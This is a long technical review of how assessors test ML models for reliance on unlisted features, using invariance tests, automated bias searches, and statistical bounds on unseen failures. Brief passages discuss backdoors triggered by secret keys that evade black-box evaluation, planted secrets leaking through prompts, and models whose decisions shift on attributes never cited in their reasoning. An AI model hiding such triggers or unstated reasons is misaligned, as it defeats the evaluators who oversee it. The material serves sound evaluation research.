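Pathology models trained on more data tend to do somewhat better on the features researchers measure. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that robustness rose with the amount of training data (a correlation of 0.692) among the 20 models Kömen and colleagues tested. None was fully robust, and correcting both the stain colours and the embeddings did not eliminate the drop in performance between centres. De Jong and colleagues found that Virchow2 and UNI2-h were more robust than their predecessors, but Phikon-v2 was less robust than the original Phikon.

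In *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) tested twelve foundation models under eleven realistic distortions. The models improved on older networks, but size seemed to help less, since mid-sized models did as well as larger ones or better. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance*, a study of soft-tissue tumours, found encouraging robustness to stains and scanners, especially when the training data included a few slides with varied staining.

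Targeted training has produced the largest improvement. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, retrained ten models to ignore differences in scanner and stain. The average PathoROB score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.72 to 0.87, and accuracy on other tasks generally improved. None of the five centres in one test collection had contributed to the retraining, so the models had not just memorised those hospitals. But the original Phikon reached only 0.63.

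This is progress on a listed attribute, but whether it extends to unlisted ones is unknown, because the benchmarks test only for reliance on the medical centre. Grisi and colleagues say that their margin requires labels for the confounder and cannot identify an unspecified one. "Medical centre" is a broad label that covers stain, scanner and local routine, so a model that does not rely on it has probably stopped using several cues that nobody named separately. But reliance on a cue common to all the centres would not affect the score.

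### Why the cases do not give a rate

Reliance on unlisted features is a practical concern for certifiers, because these records document trained models, including one with regulatory approval, that relied on features nobody had listed. The features ranged from ink to inverted colours, and researchers often recognised them only after the model was finished.

These cases are a selected sample, so they don't show that most medical models have such a fault. A failure enters the literature when somebody has suitable outside data, looks into a bad result, finds a cause and publishes it. Most studies of medical imaging models report no test for shortcuts, so nobody knows how many models would have passed one.

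Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 models are in use and researchers have found faults in 20 of them. If they have found every faulty model, 2% of the models are faulty. If they have found only one in twenty, 40% are. The same 20 cases are consistent with either rate.

The selection of cases can also exaggerate the problem, because researchers learn most from data with strong confounding. Mount Sinai's pneumonia rate of 34.2% was unusually high, partly because most of its X-rays came from inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department. In the same study, networks trained at only one of the two hospitals did not do significantly worse on X-rays from Indiana than on those from their own hospital.

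Testing at other hospitals is unlikely to reveal some faults. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" show the tube. Zech and colleagues warn that a network could learn to detect the tube. Because hospitals everywhere use chest tubes, the network's accuracy might hold up at every new site, even though it would fail on untreated patients, for whom the diagnosis matters most.

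Benchmarks such as PathoROB avoid part of the selection by applying the same test to every model in a set. They can support a statement like "all 20 models reveal the medical centre". But researchers have to name a feature before they can test for it, so such a figure cannot be used as a rate for features that nobody has named.

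## Automated searches for unlisted features

Assessors can use a program to propose attributes, write the changed inputs and run the invariance tests. The program can try hundreds of attributes, whereas a team of people might list twelve. How much this helps a certifier depends on the search's recall, which is the share of the features a model relies on that the search finds.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) built an automated search for attributes that shift a language model's decisions without appearing as reasons in its chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before answering. They call any systematic shift a bias, whether or not it is unfair.

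### From thirty inputs to a list of biases

The researchers gave seven models from 2025 three tasks: choosing which job applicants to interview, which loans to approve and which students to admit. For each task, the search went through these steps:

1. Software sorts the inputs into ten clusters of similar texts and picks three from each.
2. A language model reads those 30 inputs and proposes attributes that might sway a biased reader. It does not see the tested model's answers.
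3. Another language model writes two versions of each input, one that strengthens the attribute and one that weakens or removes it. A checker discards attributes whose edits also change something else.
4. The tested model decides on both versions, starting with about 200 inputs and doubling the number at each stage.
5. A further language model reads the reasoning. If the tested model cites the attribute as a reason in more than 30% of the cases where its decision changed, the search drops the attribute.
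6. A statistical test determines whether each remaining attribute shifts decisions.

The step that checks the edits removed a large share of the proposals, especially in hiring.

| Task | Proposed | Duplicates | Discarded for unclean edits | Left to test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 260 | 3 | 167 | 90 |
| Loans | 256 | 65 | 39 | 152 |
| Admissions | 131 | 23 | 29 | 79 |

The statistical test is McNemar's, which ignores pairs where the model decided the same way twice. Let *b* be the number of pairs where it accepted only the strengthened version, and *c* the number where it accepted only the other. The test statistic is

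(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*).

Suppose, out of 1,000 pairs, *b* is 80 and *c* is 40. The acceptance rate shifts by 4 percentage points, and the statistic is 13.3. A value this large would occur by chance about 3 times in 10,000. A search that tests 90 attributes will produce some unlikely results by chance, so Arcuschin and colleagues apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of attributes. The threshold becomes about 5.6 in 10,000, and the shift in this example is still statistically significant.

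The search reported 52 biases, with an average shift of 3.4 points. Many were gender and race biases that earlier researchers had found by hand, and these favoured women and minority applicants. Others were new. QwQ-32B, a model from Alibaba, was 4 points more likely to interview candidates whose résumés mentioned fluent Spanish, although the job did not require it. Three Google models favoured loan applications in flawless English by 2.1 to 4.8 points, and two of them also favoured formal wording. An audit limited to the usual demographic categories would have missed these new biases.

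The label a search gives a feature may be inaccurate. When the researchers tried other languages on four models, Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5 points, while French and German made little difference. They conclude that the models may be responding partly to an ethnic or cultural association rather than to language skill. This conclusion is tentative because the tests were small and preliminary and did not use the correction.

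### Reliance that the search does not report

A certifier wants to know about every irrelevant feature that affects the output, including those a model cites. In the hiring task, good English raised acceptance by 21.5 points in one follow-up test, far more than any of the 52 reported biases. The search did not report it because the model cited it in 79% of its answers. In admissions, the search dropped at least 62 of the 79 attributes untested because the models routinely cited them. An assessor could switch this filter off, but would then have to run many more tests.

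McNemar's test also measures only the net shift. If a feature turns 60 rejections into acceptances and 60 acceptances into rejections in a set of 1,000 decisions, the statistic is zero, even though 12% of the decisions changed. This keeps the search from mistaking random changes in decisions for bias, but the search would also miss a feature that helps some applicants and hurts as many others.

Small shifts are also hard to detect. With 1,000 to 2,000 pairs and the correction, the search can reliably find only shifts of about 4 to 5 points or more. In a separate check on Gemma 3 12B, the researchers measured nine attributes on all the résumés, without the filters. The four that the search had reported earlier shifted decisions by an average of 1.6 points, while the five it had not reported, such as willingness to relocate, shifted them by an average of 2.0. A non-significant result is therefore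 poor evidence that a model ignores an attribute.

Whether a model passes can also depend on how the search varies an attribute. The search produced six versions of the gender test for hiring. Some swapped pronouns, some swapped first names (Neil and Neila), and others added explicit markers such as "male Director". For GPT-4.1, three versions revealed a hidden bias, and the search dropped one because the model had cited gender. The other two produced no finding, either because the effect was not significant or because the search did not try that version on this model. For Gemma 3 27B, only one version produced a finding, but its 5-point shift was among the largest. Every finding favoured women, but an assessor who had run only one version could easily have recorded a pass for gender.

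### What 85% detection means

Arcuschin and colleagues tested whether the search could find known biases by planting 40 of them. For each one, they instructed Gemma 3 27B always to approve loans when a certain attribute was present and reject them when it was absent, or the reverse, and not to mention this in its reasoning. The search found 34 of the 40 biases (85%) and identified the direction of each correctly. In the six it missed, the language model that reads the reasoning wrongly classified the tested model as having cited the attribute.

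However, the researchers chose the 20 planted attributes from those the search had already proposed. The experiment therefore could not show whether the search would have thought of them. Recall depends on three steps:

recall = (share proposed) × (share of those with clean edits) × (share of those detected).

The 85% is an estimate of the last factor only. If, hypothetically, the search proposed half of the features a model relies on and could write clean edits for 60% of those, its recall would be 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.85, or about 26%.

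Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that biases "that the LLM does not think to propose will not be tested". They consider this limit inherent in automated hypothesis generation and suggest adding proposals from experts in the field. The small sample of inputs is part of the problem, because a feature present in 1% of inputs has only a 26% chance of appearing in 30 random ones. Inputs chosen to represent their clusters may be even less likely to contain rare features. A language model can propose features that are absent from the sample, but it must then draw on general knowledge, much as a human assessor would.

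Repeating the search can find features that a single run misses. Over five runs on loans with Gemma 3 12B, the search found a gender bias every time, biases towards good English and formal wording four times, and a bias towards ethnic minorities twice. Estimating how much a search has missed is a sampling problem, and repeated runs can help with it. But if the proposing model never suggests a feature, every run will miss it.

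### Biases that appear only in realistic settings

Assessors sometimes list the right attribute but still miss the model's reliance on it because their base inputs are too simple. Karvonen and Marks (2025) showed this for hiring in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They gave language models pairs of résumés that differed only in signs of race or gender, along with instructions not to discriminate. With a bare prompt, as in earlier studies, the models showed almost no bias.

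They then added the sort of detail a real employer would include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Interview rates now differed by up to 12 points, in favour of black and female candidates. For the open model Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap rose from 2 points to 11.

The effect was hard to predict. With details about Meta in the prompt, three leading commercial models showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models reasoned first, then returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The bias remained about as large after the researchers removed the language about diversity that came from Meta's careers page.

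This is the rain-at-dusk problem in a real system, where the missing second condition is the employer's details. Reading the models' reasoning did not reveal the problem either. Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision on 63 résumés when the demographic signal changed, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender as a factor.

A search that proposes attributes has to test them in some setting, so it can also leave features of that setting untested. Arcuschin and colleagues used realistic résumés but only one job, at Meta, and they note that other occupations might give different results.

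### Searches on image models

In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025, a different team from the one behind UrbanCars) used a language model as an agent to find the features an image model relies on. The agent forms a hypothesis about what the model relies on, generates or edits pictures to test it, and revises it based on the model's scores. It then makes new pictures with and without the suspected feature. If the scores do not clearly separate the two sets, the agent starts another round, up to ten in total.

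The team tested it on 130 models deliberately built to rely on particular features. These features were of 18 kinds, including colour, material, background and the age or gender of a person in the picture. Each model combined an ordinary object detector with a second program that lowered the score when a chosen condition was absent. For example, a bird detector might give lower scores to birds that were not on a beach.

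The benchmark mainly measured how well the agent's description predicted a model's scores on 20 new pictures, so it does not give a simple detection rate. The agent's descriptions predicted the scores better than descriptions from three simpler methods. A language model also judged which description was closer to the truth. In cases of strong reliance, it chose the agent's about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

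Ten further models each relied on two features. In the five models that needed both features together, the agent found both in 80% of cases. In the five where either feature was enough, it found both in only 20%, probably because it stopped once it had one good explanation. These percentages are rough because the groups were so small. The lower figure should still worry a certifier, because a search that stops at the first explanation can miss other features the model uses.

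The agent also found reliance that nobody had planted. CLIP, a widely used model that matches pictures with text, recognised teachers partly by their classrooms. YOLOv8, which the team tested as a detector for self-driving cars, relied on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. This is worrying because drivers are least likely to expect pedestrians away from crosswalks.

Chen and colleagues, whose image tests alter one visual attribute at a time, avoid having to name a feature before testing it. Their image generator has thousands of internal settings, called channels, each of which changes something in the picture. For each channel, the tool computes

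sensitivity = ∂(model's score) / ∂(channel setting),

which is how quickly the score changes as the setting changes. It keeps the channels with the highest sensitivity and alters each by a visible amount. Only after an alteration has moved the score does a second model describe what changed and judge whether it was relevant to the task.

This makes the search less dependent on vocabulary, but it can still miss features for other reasons. The sensitivity describes small changes around one picture, so the shortlist may omit a channel that matters only after a large change. The generator can vary only what it has learned to draw. If the runway team trained one on simulator images, it would probably never produce the faint tint of a particular camera. When a channel changes both a relevant feature and a minor one, the tool counts the whole channel as relevant, so it will not flag reliance on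 the minor feature through that channel.

### Searches on text classifiers

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses a language model to propose patterns in text, such as "the second sentence contains *never*", and to write each one as a short piece of code that returns true or false. The code checks every training example for the pattern. The method keeps patterns that correlate with a particular label in both the training data and held-out data. A language model then removes each pattern from real examples without changing their meaning, and the method measures whether the classifier's prediction changes.

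Ravuru and Srivastava applied this to classifiers that decide whether one sentence follows from another. Of ten patterns the method kept, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa, a similar model with more thorough training, on six. One pattern raised the odds of a label about tenfold, but neither model relied on it, so a strong correlation in the data does not prove that a model uses the pattern.

Those counts show how many of the proposals were correct, not how many features the search missed. A second experiment comes closer to measuring recall. It used online comments labelled for eight identity groups that researchers already knew to be linked with false judgements of toxicity. Without access to those labels, UNMASK recovered six of the eight groups but missed "male" and "female". The ten words most strongly associated with the toxicity labels were all insults and identified none of the groups.

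UNMASK can find only features that can be written as a true-or-false rule about the text, which excludes most features of topic and style. In one set of examples from a test for reward models, it rejected all 95 candidate patterns it tried. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the examples contain no cues or only cues that their rules cannot express, an uncertainty that remains after any search that finds nothing.

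### Testing for a feature missing from the data

An older statistical test can warn auditors that their data lacks a relevant feature, even if nobody has proposed that feature. Tan, Caruana and colleagues designed it in *Distill-and-Compare* (2018) for auditors who have a table of people's details, the risk scores that a secret model gave them, and what later happened to them. The auditors use the same table to train one model to imitate the risk scores and another to predict the outcomes. If the two models make their largest errors on the same people, the table probably lacks a feature that is relevant to both the scores and the outcomes.

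A simplified version shows why. Let *u* be the part of a missing feature that the recorded details cannot predict. Then

error in imitating the score = *a* × *u*,

error in predicting the outcome = *b* × *u* + noise,

where *a* is the secret model's reliance on the feature and *b* is the feature's real connection with the outcome. The errors are related only if neither *a* nor *b* is zero.

Tan and colleagues applied the test to COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend, using data obtained by the news organisation ProPublica. The correlation between the errors was between 0.10 and 0.13, which suggests that the data lacked at least one important feature. For three other scoring models, it was at or close to zero. Having too few people in the data probably does not explain the COMPAS result, since adding about 3,000 more barely improved the imitation.

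The test does not identify the missing feature. It also cannot detect a feature that is unrelated to the outcome in the audit data, even if the model relies heavily on that feature. It can catch a shortcut while the correlation that created the shortcut still holds. For a runway detector, the test would also react to legitimate content. If the table held only the twelve listed attributes, the runway's shape would count as a missing feature, so a positive result would mean little.

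Other statistical methods work only if the feature is already in the table. Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues (2026), in *From Training to Deployment*, separate causal features from spurious ones by checking whether a model's sensitivity to each column stays steady across three or more sites. Under their assumptions, steady sensitivity indicates a causal feature, but sensitivity to a nuisance feature would also look steady if that feature were distributed the same way at every site, and the method would classify it as causal.

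### Inventories from inside the network

Another approach starts from the network's internal activity. If researchers could list everything a network computes, they could look for irrelevant features without guessing them in advance.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether three common types of explanation could reveal a signal that a model relies on to someone who did not know what the signal was. One type highlights the parts of an input that affect the prediction, another measures sensitivity to a given concept, and the third ranks the training examples that most influenced the result. The researchers trained models to rely on planted signals and found the explanations ineffective at revealing them, especially when the signals were hard to see, such as a blurred background. Highlighting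 methods also sometimes indicated that a model relied on a signal it did not use.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may work after all, and proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on the same scale. It says that Adebayo and colleagues compared explanations of models that relied on a planted signal with explanations of models that did not. A certifier usually can't make that comparison, because they have only the model under review and no version known to be free of the problem.

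Sparse autoencoders come closer to a full inventory. A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that learns to rebuild another network's internal activity from a large set of components, using only a few at a time. Researchers then examine the components and try to name them. This can reveal features nobody expected, but it does not guarantee a complete list, because researchers choose the number of components and the rebuilt activity does not exactly match the original. Any feature lost in the reconstruction is missing from the list. Researchers must also decide which components are irrelevant to the task, which was already difficult with the 512 components of Valentin and colleagues' runway model.

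Experiments on race in language models show how much a single internal component can capture. Karvonen and Marks compared a model's average activity on texts about black and white people, and used the difference to define a direction *u* in its internal activity. While the model was running, they replaced each activity vector *v* with

*v′* = *v* − (⟨*v*, *u*⟩ − *m*) *u*,

where ⟨*v*, *u*⟩ measures how far *v* points along the direction and *m* is the midpoint between the two groups. This sets every input to the same neutral value. They did the same for gender. In the realistic hiring tests, the edits reduced bias to under 1 point in most cases and under 2.5 in all of them.

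The edits also removed most of the models' preference for applicants who listed a historically black college over those who listed a comparable, mostly white one, even though this cue was not used to find the direction. An internal direction can therefore cover several signs of an attribute, including some that no assessor listed. But Karvonen and Marks report that a similar attempt by Nguyen and Tan (2025) removed only about half of the bias and did not generalise well across prompts. Both methods also start from examples sorted by race, so somebody must already suspect that race matters.

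### When unlisted features distort the test

Unlisted features can also make an invariance test misleading about the attribute it is meant to measure. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they reworded one sentence and left the gender alone, the model changed 14.1% of its answers. Editing an attribute in a text also changes the wording, which could account for nearly all of the effect that looks like reliance on gender.

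One recommendation is to compare each edit with a paraphrase that changes about as many words. When this was applied to an earlier study of medical decisions, only 5 of 120 tests showed a significant effect beyond that of paraphrasing. The method can still find real bias, since it detected a clear effect of gender when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies.

This result may be enough for a fairness researcher to conclude that the model does not rely on gender. It should reassure a certifier less, because the model changes 14% of its answers after the harmless rewording in the control group. The model is therefore relying on wording, a nuisance feature that the gender test was not designed to detect.

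Benchmarks that compare different photographs, instead of edited pairs, have a related problem. In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025) examined four collections of pictures of men and women. A simple classifier given only a list of the objects in each picture guessed the person's gender correctly 71% to 81% of the time. The researchers then hid 10% of the objects or slightly blurred the background, which should not affect a measure of gender bias. The bias scores shifted by up to 175% for models that generate text and up to 43% for versions of CLIP. Changing the lighting had little effect, and lighting was only weakly related to gender in most of the collections.

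These percentages are relative to the original score, so they can look large when that score is small, although Hirota and colleagues left out cases where it was almost zero. They doubt that anyone can build a benchmark free of such features, and recommend reporting each bias score with its sensitivity to objects, backgrounds and colours. That would make the scores easier to interpret, but it covers only the features the researchers chose to vary.

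### From planted features to natural ones

The detection rates in these studies were measured on features that people or language models had already put into words. Arcuschin and colleagues planted attributes from their search's own list. Most cues in the 130 image models were written descriptions, such as "a red bus", that a program could check. The eight identity groups in the comments were ones that researchers had chosen to label.

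Language models learn from human writing, so they are probably best at proposing features that people write about. Suppose, with invented figures, that a search finds 85% of features that have a common name and 5% of those without one. If researchers test the search by planting only named features, they will measure 85% recall. If half of the features a real model relies on have no common name, the true recall is 45%.

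Li and colleagues planted both expected associations, such as an apron detector that responds more strongly when a woman wears the apron, and reversed ones. The agent described the reversed ones less accurately, which is some evidence that familiarity matters. The researchers think the language model's expectations probably limited the hypotheses it considered. Both kinds of association were easy to put into words, so accuracy may drop further for features that are hard to describe.

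Planted reliance also tends to be stronger than naturally occurring reliance. A model instructed to always approve one group is much easier to detect than one that favours it by 3 points, and the image agent did worse when the planted reliance was weaker. Most of the image models had only one planted cue, whereas a network trained on real photographs or X-rays may use many weak cues that can substitute for each other. In a similar case, where either of two features was enough, the agent found both only 20% of the time.

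Researchers could test a search on past cases where the natural feature was later found, such as the inverted colours in Mount Sinai's X-rays. But today's language models may have read about those cases, so finding the feature again would not show that they could have found it the first time. Measuring recall on natural features directly would require a complete list of the features the tested model relies on, and assessors with such a list would not need the search.

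## Sampling arguments: what random testing can bound

Assessors who can't list every feature a model relies on can still measure how often it goes wrong. Suppose the runway team records images from ordinary flights, picks some at random and compares the detector's box with the runway's true position. If the detector misses the runway whenever a camera leaves a faint tint in the ninth column of the image, any tinted images in the sample count as failures, even though nobody on the team has thought of the tint. Random tests therefore bound the failure rate from all causes, including those that nobody has listed and no automated search has found.

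Let *p* be the probability that the detector fails on a random image from its operational distribution, meaning the frequencies with which inputs occur in actual use. If the tests are independent, the chance of *n* tests in a row without a failure is

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≈ e^(−*np*).

This equals 5% when *np* = ln 20, which is about 3. After *n* random tests with no failures, the team can therefore state with 95% confidence that *p* is at most 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three. With 3,000 clean tests, the bound is 1 in 1,000. The 95% confidence means that if the true rate were above the bound, a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound, because that probability would depend on what the team knew beforehand.

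The same rule provides the sampling argument missing from the invariance tests. Suppose the assessors drew their 2,000 base images at random from operation. Each image then counts as one trial, which fails if any of its 120 altered versions moves the box too far. No image failed, so with 95% confidence at most 0.15% of operational images would fail the same procedure. There are 2,000 trials rather than 240,000 because the 120 versions of one photograph are not independent. This bound extends the claim about the twelve tested attributes from the photographs to the detector's normal use, but it does not cover any other attribute.

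### The cost of very small failure rates

Some safety-critical equipment in civil aircraft must fail less than once in a billion hours. Showing this takes about 3 billion failure-free hours by the rule of three. Running day and night, one unit would need 342,000 years to reach that total, and a thousand units would need 342 years.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked through a stricter case at NASA, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission. They calculated that testers would wait, on average, 1.14 million years to see a single failure with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

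They also considered whether testers could save time by extrapolating from the bugs they had already fixed. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. They made an exception for systems that get few inputs and can process them quickly in tests. Flight controls get ten or more inputs a second, but if a system gets one a day and testers can run one every tenth of a second, the expected test time is 1.3 years.

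Littlewood and Strigini (1993) made a similar case in the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, and returned to it in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). Their original paper also examined good engineering practice, redundancy and combinations of evidence, and concluded that these often fell several orders of magnitude short. Later writers credited them with a fixed limit, such as a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per demand. They reply that they set no such figure, because the limit depends on how much failure-free operation it is practical to observe. Cheap computing has since made far longer simulated tests possible. But as the statistical uncertainty shrinks, doubts about the simulator and the program that judges the answers matter more.

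Less demanding targets are feasible to test. To show that the runway detector fails on fewer than 1 in 100,000 approaches, the team would need about 300,000 approaches without a failure. A large airline could plausibly record that many, but someone would still have to establish where the runway was in each one.

### Adding prior evidence

Bayesian methods can reduce the amount of testing by using what assessors already know. But the usual calculation requires a complete prior distribution, which gives a probability for every possible failure rate, and few assessors could justify one. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use conservative Bayesian inference, which requires less. The assessor states a confidence *θ* that the failure rate already meets an engineering goal *ε*, and the lowest failure rate any real system could have.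 The method then uses the least favourable prior distribution consistent with those statements.

After *n* miles without a failure, the assessor's confidence that the rate is at most *p* is then at least

*θ*(1 − *ε*)^*n* / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)^*n* + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)^*n*], provided *p* is greater than *ε*.

Zhao and colleagues applied this to self-driving cars. The claim was that the cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers (1.09 per 100 million miles), and the engineering goal was one hundredth of that rate.

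| Method | Miles without a fatality for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| Classical calculation (rule of three) | 275 million |
| Conservative Bayesian, 90% prior confidence in the goal | 69 million |
| Conservative Bayesian, 10% prior confidence in the goal | 476 million |

Strong prior evidence reduces the required driving by three-quarters, but a company must first justify 90% confidence that its vehicles meet a very ambitious goal. Even then, no amount of driving supports a bound below that goal. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the prior confidence could come from simple safety systems that don't use machine learning and that engineers can verify conventionally.

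To decide how much, if at all, a passed invariance suite should raise *θ*, an assessor would need to know what share of the models that passed similar suites later proved reliable. An assessor can't get that share from the medical imaging case records, because they are a selected sample of failures.

The method can also be used to calculate how much earlier evidence still counts after the system changes. Suppose version A has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, and the company is 99% confident that version B is no worse. Version B then needs about 19 million miles of its own. If the company is only 80% confident, version B needs about 170 million miles, which is more than version A needed. A runway team that retrains its detector faces the same problem, and because retrained copies differ widely, the team has little reason to start with 99% confidence that the new version is no worse.

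Salako (*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, 2025) has since derived similar worst cases for the probability that software will run without failure in future. These methods protect an assessor from an overconfident prior distribution, but not from false statements about the system. Strigini (*Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, 2025) observes that expensive analyses supporting very low accident probabilities are "so often wrong".

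### When a failure needs a rare trigger

The rule of three also shows how easily random tests can miss a particular feature. Suppose the tint appears in 1 of every 10,000 images and always makes the detector fail. The chance that 10,000 random tests include no tinted image is

(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ e⁻¹ ≈ 37%.

If one image in 10,000 has the tint, the team needs about 30,000 random tests (ln 20 × 10,000) for a 95% chance of including at least one such image. If the tint causes a failure in only one of every five images that have it, the team needs about 150,000 tests for the same chance of seeing a failure. Even then, the team may have only one failed image from which to work out that the tint was the cause.

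Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, measured misses of this kind in language models. They planted secrets in the models and recorded the responses to every prompt in a set of 4,096, so they knew which prompts revealed a secret. In 30 combinations of model and secret, at least one prompt revealed the secret. On average, a random sample of 256 prompts would miss every leak in 41% of those combinations.

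Random testing can detect the combined effect of many rare features more easily than it can reveal any one of them. Suppose the detector relies on 1,000 features, each of which causes a failure in 1 of every million images, and no two of them occur in the same image. The total failure rate is then 1 in 1,000, and 3,000 random tests have a 95% chance of producing at least one failure. But the team can expect those tests to reveal only about three of the 1,000 features.

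### When tests and use differ

All these calculations assume the test inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs in use. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, worked out how wrong an evaluator can be when a model's behaviour depends on a hidden context that is rare in testing and common in use. One of his examples is a self-driving car that engineers test mostly in dry weather and sell to someone in a snowy region.

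In his set-up, the context appears in at most a share *ε* of test inputs and at least a share *δ* of inputs in use. Outside that context, an unsafe model gives exactly the same outputs as a safe one. Let *L* be the difference in average loss (on a scale from 0 to 1) between inputs with the context and inputs without it. Suppose an evaluator sees only the outputs on *m* independent test inputs and has to estimate the average loss in use. Whatever method the evaluator chooses, its average error on at least one of the two models is at least

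(*δL*/4) × (1 − *ε*)^*m*.

If a model fails on every snowy image and no others, and snow appears in 1 of 10,000 test images but half of the images in use, 1,000 tests leave an error of at least 11 percentage points. After 30,000 tests, this minimum falls to 0.6 points because the evaluator has probably seen snow by then.

Srivastava proves that even when an evaluator chooses each test after seeing earlier results, the worst-case error is at least (*εL*/4)(1 − *mε*). In the snow example, with 1,000 tests, this is about 0.002 percentage points. The figure is small because the proof assumes the triggers are scattered at random, so they are as rare in use as in testing. A further result covers triggers that are common in use but practically impossible to find beforehand. It requires that someone activates the behaviour with a secret cryptographic key and that the evaluator cannot compute the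 matching function. Those conditions describe a deliberate backdoor, and there is little reason to expect ordinary training to hide a camera tint so thoroughly.

These worst-case results show what black-box tests can't rule out, but they don't estimate how often real models have such triggers. Srivastava also calculates how many samples an evaluator needs when using a probe, a small detector that looks inside the model for the hidden context. But this method requires samples from actual use and a probe of known accuracy, which someone can build only if they already suspect the context.

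An assessor can sometimes limit the damage from a mismatch. If no input is more than *k* times as common in use as in the tests, the failure rate in use is at most *k* times the rate in the tests, so the bound becomes

*p* in use ≤ *k* × 3/*n*.

For a slightly busier airport, *k* might be 2. In the snow example, *k* is 5,000, so 30,000 clean tests support a bound of only 50%.

### The chance that the next finding is new

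Assessors can also apply sampling to the features themselves. Suppose they run an automated search many times, and it reports 200 findings, each of which identifies a feature the model relies on. Many findings repeat earlier ones, but 12 of the features appear only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next finding will be a new feature is

features found exactly once / total findings = 12/200 = 6%.

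To see why this works, imagine removing one of the 200 findings at random. It would have been new to the other 199 only if its feature appears once in the list, and that is true of 12 findings. In symbols, if each finding has probability *pᵢ* of being feature *i*, the expected number of features found exactly once, divided by the number of findings *N*, is

Σ *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)^(*N*−1),

which is the expected chance that a finding is new after *N* − 1 earlier ones. Statisticians call this chance the unseen mass or missing mass. Alan Turing developed the method while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953.

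The estimate is rough for small samples. *NOVA* (2026) gives a standard error bound on the order of 1/√*N*. For 200 findings, that is about 7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate, so a careful assessor would not promise that the chance is below 10%.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brought the method into software testing, especially fuzzing, in which a tool runs a program on many generated inputs. A "species" here is a kind of program behaviour that testers choose to track. If a fuzzer has run a million inputs and 50 kinds of behaviour have appeared exactly once, the estimated chance that the next input shows a new behaviour is 50 in a million. As *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out, this estimate is useful even when the fuzzer has found no errors. The first error would be a new behaviour, so an error on the next input can be no more likely than a new behaviour.

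The runway assessors can't apply this directly to their invariance results, because 240,000 passes contain no findings to count. They would have to count something else as species. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) adapts the method to estimate how much of a machine-learning system's use falls in operating states with too little data to support reliable predictions. This could show the team that it has hardly tested wet runways at dusk, for example, but someone first has to define the states, and those definitions can omit relevant features just as the list of tested attributes can.

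A bound that holds with 95% confidence when checked at one fixed time holds with less confidence if testers check it repeatedly and stop when it looks good, because each check is another chance for luck to produce a low figure. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, designed a bound on the chance of an unseen kind of failure that holds however often the developer checks it.

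Their method works like a series of bets. Imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets against the hypothesis that the chance of a new kind of failure is at least *u*. Each test multiplies the gambler's money by

1 + *λ*(*u* − *new*),

where *new* is 1 if the test reveals a new kind of failure and 0 otherwise, and *λ* sets the size of the bet. If the chance really is *u* or more, the gambler can't expect to gain, and the probability of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. A gambler who does reach 20 therefore has good grounds to reject the hypothesis. With *λ* = 1 and *u* = 1%, this takes 302 tests without a new failure, close to the 300 that the rule of three gives. The full method mixes bets of different sizes and starting times, since the chance of a new kind of failure falls as testing goes on.

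The method gave tighter bounds on records of real coding sessions with AI agents than a Good-Turing bound did, even though the Good-Turing bound made no allowance for repeated checks. Li and colleagues also adapted the method to tests drawn from a different distribution than the inputs met in use, and to cheap, imperfect judges of failure. The basic guarantee assumes that inputs are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and that the tester can recognise a failure and tell whether it is new.

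### The number of features still unseen

Many features can remain undiscovered even when the chance of finding a new one is low, because a million undiscovered features could together account for a tiny share of findings. The statistician I. J. Good doubted that anyone can usually do better than a lower bound on the number of species, since there may be "a very large number of extremely rare species".

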